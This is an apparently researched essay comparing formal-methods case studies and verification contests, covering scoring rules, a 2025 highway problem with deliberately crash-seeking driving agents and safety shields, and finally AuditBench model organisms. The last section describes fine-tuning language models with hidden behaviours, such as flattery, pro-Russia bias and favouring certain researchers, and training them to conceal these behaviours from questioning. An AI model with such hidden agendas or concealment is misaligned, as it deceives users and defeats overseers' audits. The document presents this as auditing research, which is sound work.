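| SCR, a notation based on tables | All needs, one office | 12 | SCR* toolset, Salsa | Inspection and user scenarios; automatic consistency checks |
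| FoReST, real-time logic with object-oriented structure | All needs, whole floor | 20–25 | Editor and syntax checker | Review and tracing; completeness checked by hand |
| Timed traces | Ten needs, one office | 10–15 | None | None |
| RSML-e, a state-machine language | All needs except response time, whole floor | Not available | NIMBUS simulator, prototyping tool | User scenarios; automatic type checks |

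Three of the remaining criteria hardly separate the solutions. All six are modular, and all except the RSML-e solution are easy to trace back to the text and support reuse. The solutions differ in description style, since some describe how the system operates and others state the properties it must have, but neither style is better in itself.

Börger and Gotzhein left the ranking to the reader. They explained that the contributions had different objectives, which had influenced the choice of languages, methods and tools. They also relied mainly on what the authors told them and did not analyse the solutions in depth.

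The solutions are hard to rank. The ASM team needed 14 days for the whole floor and the SCR team 12 for a single office, but dividing days by rooms would be misleading, because a specifier who has described one office can often reuse the description for the next. The timed-trace team carried its development from high-level needs down to all the implementation details for its office, but the table has no column for that, and with ten needs and no tools the solution looks weakest. The entries under "correctness" are just as hard to compare, because they include reviews, simulations and type checks. A type check can show that nobody has added a lamp to a number of minutes, but not that the lamp comes on when someone enters the room.

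Egon Börger was both an editor of the comparison and an author of the ASM solution. The synopsis mentions a drawback or missing feature for each of the other five solutions, such as the poor readability of PVS for newcomers or the lack of arrays in RSML-e, but none for the ASM solution. This may be favouritism, or it may be because the descriptions came largely from the authors, and some authors volunteer faults more readily than others. Readers can't tell which, so it would be better to have the comparison written by someone who didn't contribute a solution.

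### Who entered the ABZ rounds

The ABZ organisers did not publish a comparative table of this kind, so the clearest common measure of success in their rounds is acceptance into the proceedings. The counts below cover the methods used in accepted papers from three rounds, and are based on the titles in the contents pages and the editors' prefaces.

| Method | 2014, landing gear | 2020, car lights | 2023, arrival manager | Total |
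|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, Event-B and Hybrid Event-B | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Abstract State Machines | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Alloy and its extension Electrum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fiacre, a language for real-time systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low-level program code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 11 | 6 | 4 | 21 |

Three groups wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 21 papers: those of Amel Mammar and Régine Laleau, of Michael Leuschel, and of Angelo Gargantini and Elvinia Riccobene. Their share grew from 4 of 11 papers in 2014 to 4 of 6 in Raschke, Méry and Houdek's proceedings (2020) and 3 of 4 in Glässer, Campos and colleagues' proceedings. Every accepted paper on the arrival manager had at least one author who had also published on the car lights.

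According to Boniol and colleagues, the programme committee reviewed and chose the landing gear papers, and eight of the eleven have a committee member among their authors. Conferences normally keep members out of decisions about their own work, and in a small field the best reviewers are also the people most likely to enter. In 2023, the two people who wrote the arrival manager problem ran the review of the solutions. They rejected only one submission, while the conference rejected 20 of the 38 other papers. Acceptance meant that the reviewers considered a solution worth presenting, which does not establish that it met the requirements.

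More than half of the papers use B or a related method. This could be due to the venue, a good fit between the method and the problems, or the skill of a few teams.

The venue explains much of the B family's share. ABZ grew partly out of the B community's own conference, and people who already attend a conference are more likely to try its problem. The B family's share was six of eleven, three of six and two of four. It stayed close to half although the problems ranged from hydraulics to a system that shares decisions with air traffic controllers. If a method's fit to the problem were decisive, the share should have varied more. The Light Control study also points to the venue, because none of its six solutions used B, although B was already well established in 2000 and switching lamps in a building is not so different from switching lamps on a car. But the venue can't be the whole explanation,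 because Z, VDM and TLA+ also belong to the ABZ family and none of them appears in the table.

There is less evidence for fit. Boniol and colleagues wrote that the landing gear was not obviously suited to state-based methods, and that they wanted to see how well the ABZ methods would handle it, so they are unlikely to have chosen it to favor B. The two Fiacre papers are a better example of fit, since Fiacre can express time directly and most of the landing gear requirements involve time limits. Fiacre does not appear in the two later rounds, but two papers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

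Skill is the hardest of the three to isolate, because the returning groups mostly brought the same method each time. Leuschel's group, for example, had the advantage of its own tool, ProB, as it did with the railway problem. The landing gear solutions in the B family differed greatly in what they covered, which suggests that the team mattered at least as much as the notation. To separate the effect of the team from that of the method, the organisers would need several teams using one method and one team using several methods. They would also need reports from teams that gave up. If a team tried the landing gear in VDM and abandoned it, the proceedings do not record the attempt.

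### VerifyThis: two days and a panel of judges

Some contests were designed to have judges. VerifyThis has taken place every year since 2011 except 2020. *VerifyThis 2022 Program Verification Competition*, by Farrell, Lammich and colleagues, describes a two-day event in Munich. The organisers present each challenge in ordinary language and pseudocode. Teams then have a fixed time to state the requirements formally, write a program and prove that it meets them. Under the rules (VerifyThis, 2026), teams may use any programming language and any verification technology, and the judges assess correctness, completeness and elegance.

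The time limit removes one weakness of the Light Control table, because nobody has to trust the entrants' own figures for effort. Judges can also give credit for a partial proof or a well-chosen requirement, which would be hard to automate, but they have no unit for measuring elegance. LMF (2026), a French formal-methods laboratory, reports that 24 teams took part in Turin in 2026. Two of its researchers, Li-yao Xia and Jacques-Henri Jourdan, won the main prize, and a third, Jean-Christophe Filliâtre, was the best one-person team. The laboratory may have done well because of its tools or its people, and the organisers could find out which only by making the teams swap tools.

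The 2026 rules also allow AI tools as long as teams name them, so a good result may now be partly due to a language model. One stated aim of VerifyThis is to evaluate how usable verification tools are, but experts who enjoy proving programs correct under time pressure are a rather unusual sample for that purpose. The challenges are also limited to the input-output behaviour of programs, such as whether a sorting routine returns its input in the right order. A boiler controller, which is supposed to run for months and react to its surroundings, does not fit this format.

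### SV-COMP: the arithmetic of a wrong answer

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) does not involve people in the contest itself. Its *Call for Participation* defines a task as a program and a specification, and requires the tool to work on it without interaction. The tool answers that the program is safe or unsafe, or gives no answer. The organisers know the expected result for each task, so a script can calculate the score.

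The contest has become very large. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (2025) reports that the number of tasks in the language C rose from 30,300 in 2024 to 33,353 in 2025. The 2026 edition had 36,402, according to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. The organisers ran 74 verification tools, each with at most 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The points have been the same since 2021:

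| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +2 | −32 |
| Unsafe | +1 | −16 |

No answer earns nothing. Suppose a tool has found no fault in a program, and the probability that the program is safe is p. The average score for answering "safe" is then

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is positive only if p is greater than 32/34, or about 94%. For the answer "unsafe", with probability q that the program really has a fault, the average is

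q − 16(1 − q) = 17q − 16,

which is positive only if q is greater than 16/17. This is also about 94%, so "safe" doubles the stakes without changing how sure the tool should be. A tool that answers "safe" for 100 programs and is right about 90 of them loses 140 points. If it is right about 95, it gains 30.

In practice, the threshold is often higher because SV-COMP also asks for a *witness*, a file with evidence for the answer, such as a path to the fault, which a second tool has to confirm. In categories that require witnesses, a correct answer with an unconfirmed witness earns nothing, while a wrong answer still incurs the full penalty. ESBMC-kind, which came second in the largest category, earned points on 7,273 tasks there and gave correct but unconfirmed answers on another 2,456, about a quarter of its correct answers. If a quarter of a tool's correct "safe" answers earn nothing, the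 average reward for a correct "safe" answer is 1.5 points, and the tool should give that answer only when it is more than 95.5% likely to be correct.

The leading tools are wrong far less often than this. Ultimate Automizer, the overall winner in 2026, gave 10 wrong answers and earned points on 16,550 tasks. It left about half of the tasks unanswered, probably in many cases because it ran out of time or memory.

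These penalties suit tools that aim to prove programs correct, but they are much harsher on tools for everyday bug-finding. Infer is a program analyser from Facebook that Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Spotify also use. At VMCAI (2026), a verification conference, its developers described it as an industrial-strength tool for large production codebases. Yet its lowest category score at SV-COMP in 2026 was −131,447. Suppose such a tool reports 100 faults, of which 70 are real. A programmer might find the list useful, but under these rules the tool gains 70 points for the real faults and loses 480 for the 30 false ones, for a score of −410.

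Facebook did not enter Infer in SV-COMP. Kettl and Lemberger wrote an adapter for it, described in *The Static Analyzer Infer in SV-COMP* (2022), partly because no figures for its precision were available. Infer was very fast, reaching three quarters of its verdicts in less than a second. But it missed an overflow after they added one irrelevant line to a short program, and it raised a false alarm about a faulty line in a function that the program never called. The poor score therefore reflects real mistakes, but the contest's rules determine how much they count. In SV-COMP, one false alarm cancels the points from 16 correct reports, even though a programmer who ignores it loses only a minute.

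### How the categories chose the winner

Ultimate Automizer won the overall ranking for C programs in 2026 although CPAchecker, in second place, earned points on 5,082 more tasks and gave fewer wrong answers. The reason is the way Beyer and Strejček combine the categories. They divide each category's score by its number of tasks and average the results, so that every category counts equally. Their published scores give the following points per task:

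| Category | Tasks | CPAchecker | Ultimate Automizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a forbidden function | 14,375 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic overflow | 8,218 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Termination | 2,146 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Average of the six | | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Termination, the question of whether a program always finishes, accounts for 6% of the tasks and a sixth of the result. Without that category, CPAchecker would have won. It would also have won, by 30,780 points to 29,363, if the organisers had added up the six category scores. Weighting the categories equally is defensible, because otherwise the largest category would dominate and anyone could shift the ranking by contributing thousands of similar programs. But people chose how to divide the tasks into six categories,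 and here that choice determined the winner.

The organisers also publish separate rankings for finding faults and for proving programs safe. The fault-finding ranking now includes termination, and the safety ranking was new in 2026. Symbiotic ranked first for finding faults and Ultimate Automizer for proving safety. These rankings are probably more helpful than the overall one for a user who needs only one of the two.

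As at ABZ, some organisers are also entrants, and the same names return. Dirk Beyer, one of the two chairs, works at LMU Munich, which entered CPAchecker. Ultimate Automizer has won the overall ranking four times in a row, according to Ultimate's *Awards* page. Unlike in the Light Control study, outsiders can check the result. The organisers publish the tools, tasks, scripts and results, so a team that doubts its score can rerun the contest. A jury with a representative of each registered tool settles disputes, and the organisers exclude tasks they had to change after the deadline.

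Skill still matters, but mostly before the final run. In a training phase, teams can submit a tool repeatedly, look at its mistakes on the public tasks and fix them. In 2026, the organisers carried out about 7.5 million verification runs during training and 1.07 million in the contest itself. Beyer and Strejček exclude 29 of the 74 tools from the ranking because they had no active team to make such repairs. The training also creates a real risk of overfitting, one of Sim's dangers.

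### RERS: programs built around known answers

The Rigorous Examination of Reactive Systems (RERS) challenge generates new programs for each round to counter overfitting. Its founders had taken part in a 2010 contest for tools that learn a machine's behaviour by observing it. The contest's organisers used randomly generated machines and ranked the tools by their answers to a questionnaire. Some less accurate models scored better than more accurate ones, and participants tuned their tools to features of the random machines that real systems did not share.

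For a typical sequential program, the RERS organisers start with about 100 requirements, such as "after a request, an answer eventually follows". They build a small model that satisfies around ten of them and use a model checker to find out which of the others hold. Then they enlarge the model and turn it into program code, in steps that do not change which requirements hold. The finished program can be too complex for any existing tool, but the organisers still know which requirements it satisfies from checking the small model.

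Knowing the right verdict in advance is a considerable advantage over voting. SV-COMP also ranks the tools that check witnesses, and for most witnesses nobody knows the right verdict beforehand, so the organisers accept a verdict if at least two tools have judged the witness and at least 75% of them agree. A tool can therefore lose points if it is the only one to detect a subtle mistake.

The generator can also control how many steps a run needs to expose a fault. In newer RERS programs, the organisers can guarantee that a requirement fails, but that no run shorter than, say, 50 steps shows the failure. A participant who searches 40 steps, finds nothing and reports that the requirement holds will be wrong. However, generated code may not resemble anything a programmer would write. The organisers partly addressed this problem in 2019 by starting from models supplied by ASML, a Dutch maker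 of semiconductor equipment.

RERS (2022) describes the challenge as "free-style". Participants submit answers, which they may obtain with any combination of tools and without a time limit. This encourages them to combine methods, but, as at VerifyThis, the results reflect both the tools and the people using them.

The organisers have also changed the penalty for wrong answers several times. Suppose a participant reports that 100 requirements hold and is right about 90 of them:

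| Rules | Points for 90 correct answers | Penalty for 10 wrong ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RERS 2012 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| RERS 2013–2015 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| RERS 2016 | 90 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | −934 |
| RERS 2019 | 180 | 10² = 100 | 80 |
| SV-COMP 2026 | 180 | 320 | −140 |

The answers are identical in every row. Whether this participant did well depends on how much harm the organisers think a wrong "it holds" would do, which depends on what the program is for. RERS has reduced this effect by also giving medals, which any number of participants can win if they make no mistakes, and a jury prize for the most original approach.

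### Requirements as part of the test

Automatic scoring solved several of the problems with self-reported results. All SV-COMP entrants in a category work on the same programs and properties, so an entrant that skips the difficult part of a task loses the points for it. SV-COMP also publishes failures, including scores far below zero.

To achieve this, the organisers had to write the requirements themselves. In SV-COMP and RERS, the formal property is part of the task, and an entrant would get no credit for noticing that it contradicted the customer's wishes. Many of the useful discoveries in the earlier problems were flaws in the requirements, such as the missing constraint in the library text or the dialysis rule that could not be true as written. In VerifyThis, entrants do write requirements, but human judges have to assess them, and the challenges are kept small enough to finish in a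 short session.

To include the steam boiler in SV-COMP, somebody would have to write a controller in C, add a model of the boiler and its sensors, and state as a formal property that the water stays within the danger limits. That person would also have to decide whether the level sensor can stick undetected at a plausible value, and the expected answer can depend on that decision. If the sensor can stick this way, the expected answer is "unsafe", and a tool earns one point for finding the fault. If the model assumes that every sensor failure is detected, the expected answer is "safe", and a tool earns two points for proving it. Nobody would earn points in the second case for pointing out that the assumption is false.

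## The highway problem of 2025, which supplied unsafe driving agents

The expected answer to an SV-COMP task depends on the assumptions built into the program. The organisers of ABZ 2025 in Düsseldorf had to make such assumptions twice, once in a written specification of a self-driving car's surroundings and once in a simulator to run the car in. The two sets of assumptions differed in at least six ways, so a proof about the specification could be correct and still not apply to the car in the simulator.

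### What the entrants received

Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk wrote the problem. A computer-controlled car, the *ego vehicle*, must drive along a one-way highway with one or more lanes without hitting another car. Entrants received a requirements text, a simulator called highway-env and several trained driving agents. The organisers' repository, *ABZ 2025 Case Study*, also contains scripts for training and testing agents and pictures of five traffic situations. In one, the ego vehicle has to stay in its lane because a car in the next lane is too close. In another, two cars move into the centre lane from opposite sides at the same time.

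The agents are neural networks that learned to drive by *reinforcement learning*. During training, a network tries actions in the simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and learns which actions earn the most reward. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, describes the agents in detail. An agent observes its own car and the four closest cars ahead within 200 metres. It chooses to speed up, slow down, change nothing, or move one lane left or right.

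The problem supplied a *base* agent and an *adversarial* agent for the single-lane road, and another pair for the multi-lane road. Training penalised the base agents for collisions and rewarded them for speed and for keeping right. It rewarded the adversarial agents for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes, so the organisers knew in advance that these agents were unsafe, as researchers do when they train a language model to misbehave.

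In the earlier ABZ problems, entrants designed the controller. In the 2025 problem the controller already existed and nobody could read its reasoning, so an obvious solution was a safety shield, which checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety filter" for the wider class of mechanisms that keep a running system within provably safe states, even if its main controller would not.

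Schweitzer Online lists five solutions, which use Abstract State Machines, online model checking, a process algebra, a tool called Stark, and KeYmaera X. None of the titles mentions B or Event-B, although about half of the papers in the 2014, 2020 and 2023 rounds used the B family. This is some evidence that the fit between problem and method matters, since trained networks and continuous motion are difficult to treat in B. Another possible reason is that Leuschel's group, a regular B entrant, set the problem this time.

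### The safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) as a mathematical model of the minimum that every self-driving car must do to be safe. The ABZ text suggested using its formula for the distance between a car and the one in front:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)² / (2·β_min) − v_f² / (2·β_max))

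The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and that the rear car is accelerating at that moment. It has four terms:

- v_r·ρ is the distance that the rear car covers at its current speed v_r during its response time ρ.
- ½·a_max·ρ² is the extra distance it covers because it is accelerating at the maximum rate a_max during that time.
- (v_r + ρ·a_max)² / (2·β_min) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has now reached, if its brakes deliver only the minimum rate β_min.
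- v_f² / (2·β_max) is the braking distance of the front car from speed v_f at the maximum rate β_max. The formula subtracts this distance because the front car keeps moving forward while it stops.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the acceleration and both braking rates are 5 m/s². With a response time of one second, the safe distance is

30 + 2.5 + 122.5 − 90 = 65 metres.

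With a response time of a tenth of a second, it is

3 + 0.025 + 93.025 − 90 = 6.05 metres.

The quicker response saves 59 metres, although a car at this speed covers only 27 metres in the 0.9 seconds saved. Most of the rest comes from assuming that the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. A full second of acceleration lengthens its braking distance from 90 to 122.5 metres.

Braking strength matters as much as response time. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 3 m/s² while the front car brakes at 5 m/s², the safe distance rises to 147 metres with the slow response and 68 metres with the quick one. An agent that has only driven with perfect brakes has no reason to keep such a distance.

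### The Bergamo shield

Bombarda and colleagues at the University of Bergamo built a shield directly from this formula. They wrote its rules as an Abstract State Machine and had an interpreter run the model during the drive, much as the Düsseldorf team had done with a B model and real trains. They compared three versions on the single-lane road. The "safe" version brakes when the gap is smaller than the RSS distance. The "super safe" version always assumes that the ego vehicle is at top speed and the car in front is standing still. The "fast" version is like the safe one but also speeds up when the gap is much larger than necessary. For the three-lane road, they added a rule that moves the car one lane to the right when that lane is free.

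A model checker verified, among other things, that whenever the gap is too small, the shield's next action is "slower". This property is almost the same as the shield's rule, as in the Abstract State Machine solution to the landing gear problem. The check shows that the model applies the rule, but the evidence that the rule prevents collisions comes from simulation.

Each run lasted 100 simulated seconds or until a crash. These are the results for the single-lane road with one decision per second:

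| Agent | Shield | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| Base | Super safe | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Base | Safe | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Base | Fast | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| Adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| Adversarial | Super safe | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Adversarial | Safe | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Adversarial | Fast | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |

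Across all roads and settings, 210 of 400 runs without a shield ended in a crash, compared with 1 of 800 with a shield. But the adversarial agents caused 200 of the 210 crashes. Without a shield, the base agents never crashed on the single-lane road and crashed in 10 of 100 runs on the three-lane road. With the shield, they did not crash in another 100 three-lane runs. This is a real improvement, although a true crash rate of up to about 3% could still produce no crashes in 100 runs.

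Crash counts can also be misleading, because a car standing still on a highway doesn't drive into anything. The problem shows up in the distance column. The adversarial agent without a shield and the base agent with the super safe shield both travelled about 80 metres on average, but the adversarial agent crashed within seconds, while the base agent slowly came to a stop. The base agent tends to slow down when it can't see a car ahead, and the shield does nothing in that situation. By braking early, the super safe shield brought this situation about sooner. Bombarda and colleagues had seen the base agent's performance get worse over time without a shield, so they extended the runs from the 40 seconds in the problem text to 100 to measure the decline.

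With the adversarial agent, which always tries to accelerate, the safe shield changed 51 of the 100 decisions in every run. The car therefore probably alternated between speeding up and slowing down.

The one crash with a shield happened on the three-lane road. The shield detected only the four closest cars, which were all in other lanes, so it did not detect the car ahead in its own lane until it was too late. No crash occurred in 100 runs with two decisions per second. More frequent decisions let the shield react sooner once a car is detected, but they do not remove this blind spot.

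The shield took at most about 6 seconds of computing time for 200 decisions, or 30 milliseconds each. Bombarda and colleagues call this overhead negligible. It was almost a third of the total running time in the configuration where the shield took longest, but it is small compared with the half second between decisions. It would matter more with a response time of a tenth of a second, which shortens the safe distance to 6 metres.

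### A proof for one lane

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) started from the text of the problem rather than from the agents. They modeled two cars in one lane, where the other car may accelerate or brake in any physically possible way. The ego vehicle's controller picks an acceleration at least every T seconds. If its choice fails a safety test, a backup brakes instead. The water tank had the same design, with a controller that could pick any flow that passed the test.

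If the ego vehicle is behind, the cars must start from positions where

x_e + v_e² / (2·B_min) + L ≤ x_o + v_o² / (2·B_max).

Here x_e and v_e are the position and speed of the ego vehicle, x_o and v_o are those of the other car, and L is the length of a car. The left side is the point where the ego vehicle would stop with its weakest braking, plus one car length. The right side is the point where the other car would stop with its hardest braking. The condition includes no term for response time because the controller gets a turn immediately. On every turn, the safety test adds the distance the ego vehicle will cover before the next turn.

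Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that cars driven by an abstract controller never collide, however long the journey is, even if response time and braking force vary along the way. No number of 100-second simulations could establish this. A similar proof covers an ego vehicle that has to accelerate away from a car behind it. However, the agents are neural networks, and the proofs are about the abstract controller.

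To connect the two, Prebet and colleagues derived a formula from the model that determines which actions are provably safe for any given positions and speeds. They used it in three ways:

- In *monitoring*, a program checks the network's action and brakes instead if the action fails.
- In *shielding*, the program works out all the safe actions first, and the network chooses among them.
- In *verification*, a tool called NCubeV checks before the drive whether the network would choose a safe action in every situation covered by the proof.

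Monitoring and shielding both fit the usual definition of a safety shield, but a shielded network can still take its second-best action, while a monitored one has to brake.

### A network that never crashed, until the cars ahead braked

Prebet and colleagues discovered that "faster" and "slower" meant something different in the simulator than in the text, so they could not use the supplied agents. They changed the simulator's settings and trained a new network with two layers of 256 nodes. The network did not crash in 1,000 simulated drives.

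Prebet and colleagues then tried to verify the network. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV had found 14,917 regions of counterexamples, each a set of similar situations in which the network chooses an action that is not provably safe. Many of these actions do no harm as long as the car ahead keeps going. But when they started simulations from these situations, they found 538 crashes with the traffic unchanged, all of which the ego vehicle could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

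They also ran 1,000 drives from ordinary safe starting positions, but with a car ahead that braked hard and an ego vehicle with weak brakes, both of which the specification permits. The network crashed in 996 of these drives on its own and in none with monitoring or shielding. In the simulator's normal traffic, shielding did not lower the network's average reward, and monitoring lowered it by about 5%, probably because monitoring brakes even when keeping the same speed would be safe.

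The same network therefore had a crash rate of 0% in the simulator and 99.6% under conditions that the text allowed. Real drivers seldom make emergency stops, so the second figure does not predict how often the network would crash on real roads. But the purpose of a safe distance is to prevent crashes during emergency stops, and the network had not learned to keep one.

### Where the text and the simulator disagreed

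Prebet and colleagues traced the crashes to several differences between the specification and the simulator:

| | Specification | Simulator | Attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faster" and "slower" | Accelerate or brake | Raise or lower a target speed | Switch to direct actions and train new networks |
| Ego vehicle's brakes | May be weaker than the maximum | Always at the maximum | Test with the weakest braking; later assume a single rate |
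| Cars ahead | May brake as hard as possible | Hardly ever brake hard | Make cars start emergency stops at random |
| Starting positions | Any admissible situation | A small selection | Take 80% from the region where the proof applies |
| Motion | Continuous | In short steps | Repeat crashes with shorter steps |
| Speed | Between zero and the maximum | Occasionally outside these limits | Relax the shield's check on speed |

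The first difference could reverse the effect of a command. In the simulator's default settings, "slower" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's actual speed towards the target. If the car is doing 10 m/s and the target is 20, "slower" changes the target to 15 and the car accelerates. Under the specification, the same command always brakes a moving car. The repair could also go wrong, because the acceleration setting expects a minimum and a maximum. If a user enters a list of accelerations instead, the simulator fills in values between the first two.

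The behaviour of the cars ahead probably had the largest effect on training. The simulator controls them with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study traffic jams. It suits that purpose because jams depend on how most drivers behave most of the time. An agent learning from such traffic almost never encounters an emergency stop, so a reward for speed encourages it to drive too close to the car ahead.

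Shielding, one of the safety methods, normally includes a check that the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In early experiments, the simulator differed so much from the model that this check would have switched off the shield in most situations, so Prebet and colleagues kept only the most safety-critical part of the check.

Prebet and colleagues then tried to train a better network. Cars in the new training traffic had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round, and all braking was assumed to be at 5 m/s². They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 nodes because verification time grows exponentially with network size. The small network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind braking cars. But verification found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations from these produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars.

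These numbers are higher than those for the large network, but they don't show that the small one drives worse, because NCubeV checked the large network with two cars on the road and the small one with up to five, and made different assumptions about braking. The results for both networks do show that 1,000 drives without a crash are weak evidence of safety.

### Crashes that the proof had ruled out

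Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 behind braking cars, the ego vehicle crashed even if it braked immediately. This happened because the simulator calculates motion with the *Euler method*, which divides time into short steps and treats the speed as constant within each step.

A car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop. In the simplest version of the Euler method, the car keeps its old speed until the end of each step, so it travels slightly too far. With ten steps a second, it stops after 91.5 metres, and with a hundred, after 90.15. The error is proportional to the speed, so for a front car braking from 10 m/s, it is only half a metre at ten steps a second. The gap between the two cars therefore shrinks by a metre more than it should. If the proof guarantees a gap of half a metre, the simulator reports a crash.

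When Prebet and colleagues used shorter steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network itself remained. So a network could be safe in the simulator but unsafe under the text, and the simulator sometimes produced a crash after braking that was safe under the text.

The organisers could easily have tested for some of these problems by running a controller that only brakes, starting from positions that satisfy the condition in the proof, behind a car that brakes as hard as possible. Any crash would have meant that the text and the simulator differed on the actions, the brakes or the motion. This test would not have revealed that the normal traffic hardly ever brakes, but counting the emergency stops in the training data would have.

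Prebet and colleagues treated the text as correct and the simulator as faulty. They acknowledged that this is not always the right choice, and asked whether they should have built a different model to match the simulator's target speeds. They justified their choice by noting that a specification existed. Many simulators have none, so a researcher who finds a mismatch cannot consult a document to decide whether the model or the simulator is wrong.

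The mismatch also limits what the Bergamo results show. Bombarda and colleagues tested their shield on the supplied agents in the supplied traffic. Their experiments show that it can stop an agent from driving into the car ahead, but they include few cases where the car ahead brakes suddenly. Their "slower" command presumably also acted on a target speed, so the property they verified did not guarantee that the car would brake.

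### What "safe" meant

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) built a shield with a different safety requirement. The *time to collision* with any other car, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, must never fall below two seconds. They took this limit from a Japanese safety standard and the United Nations guidelines on collision warnings.

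In each cycle, the agent ranks its possible actions from best to worst. The shield copies the current traffic into a formal model and searches for a way the top action could violate the requirement before the next cycle. If it finds one, it checks the next action, and it allows the first action for which it finds no violation. The search is quick because it starts from the current situation and looks only one cycle ahead. Tran and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with only minor losses in efficiency.

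Looking one cycle ahead is enough only if the car can still avoid a collision in the next cycle. The condition in the KeYmaera X proof guarantees this, but a limit on the time to collision does not. The table shows the difference in four simple situations, again with 5 m/s² for acceleration and braking. The last column uses a fixed distance of 20 metres, the rule in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same simulator.

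| Speed of ego vehicle and front car | Gap | RSS, 1 s response | RSS, 0.1 s response | Time to collision at least 2 s | At least 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 m/s | 10 m | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 30 and 30 m/s | 25 m | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 30 and 20 m/s | 25 m | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| 8 and 2 m/s | 10 m | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

No two columns are the same. The third situation is the most serious. Two of the rules permit it because the time to collision is 2.5 seconds and the gap is more than 20 metres. But if the front car brakes hard, it stops 65 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's present position, and the ego vehicle needs 90 metres to stop even if it responds instantly, so a collision is unavoidable. In the fourth situation, the time-to-collision rule is stricter than RSS with a quick response, so neither rule is simply a weaker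 form of the other.

Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025), in *On The Road Again (Safely)*, studied robustness instead. They wrote their own driving agent in Stark, a tool for analysing physical systems under uncertainty, and modelled the other cars as its environment. They then disturbed this environment and used statistical model checking to estimate how well the agent kept to its safety requirements. Their main analysis therefore concerns a controller with readable rules, which is easier to analyse than the networks the organisers had supplied, though they also discuss how Stark could be used to validate agents trained by reinforcement learning.

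Teams using the same simulator did not all work on the same task. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earns a reward for driving in the leftmost lane, whereas the ABZ base agent earned one for keeping right. Prebet and colleagues trained new networks and changed the actions and traffic, while Bombarda and colleagues kept the original networks, actions and traffic. One group reports no crashes in 1,000 shielded drives behind braking cars and the other reports one in 800 shielded runs, but these figures can't be used to rank the two methods.

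Still, the results are easier to compare than those from the steam boiler problem, where entrants covered different parts of the problem and many submitted nothing that could be run. Two of the groups here counted crashes in versions of the same program, and the remaining differences are mostly settings that somebody could change back. Prebet and colleagues put their proofs and experiments online, so another team could test its own shield behind their braking cars. The Bergamo shield would be a good candidate, because the RSS formula assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, which rarely happened in the original simulator.

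## Language models deliberately trained to misbehave

Anyone who ran the highway simulator could see the adversarial agents crash, but misbehaviour in a language model can be much harder to see. If a model slightly favours one country whenever it discusses foreign policy, each answer may look reasonable on its own. Some alignment researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way, so that they know what there is to find, and then test whether people or tools that haven't been given the answer can find it. They call such a model a *model organism*. The behaviour they train into it is a *planted fault*.

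The RERS organisers get the known answers for their programs from a model checker, whereas the makers of a model organism train a network and then sample its behaviour. The makers know what fault they meant to plant, but training may also have changed the model in ways they did not intend. These side effects can make the fault much easier to find, and they help some methods more than others.

### How to plant a fault and hide it

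Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, present a public collection of 56 model organisms. They started with an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and trained copies of it to play PRISM-4, an invented model from an invented company. Each copy has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one always flatters the user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives researchers from the AI company Anthropic only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Making each organism took three steps:

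1. They planted the behaviour by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Half of the organisms learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described evaluators observing the behaviour in PRISM-4.
2. They trained the model to keep the secret, because many models admitted the behaviour when asked. A program extracted confessions, and another language model rewrote them to remove the revealing parts. In the weaker version of this training, the organism learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. In the stronger version, it also learned to avoid the original confessions.
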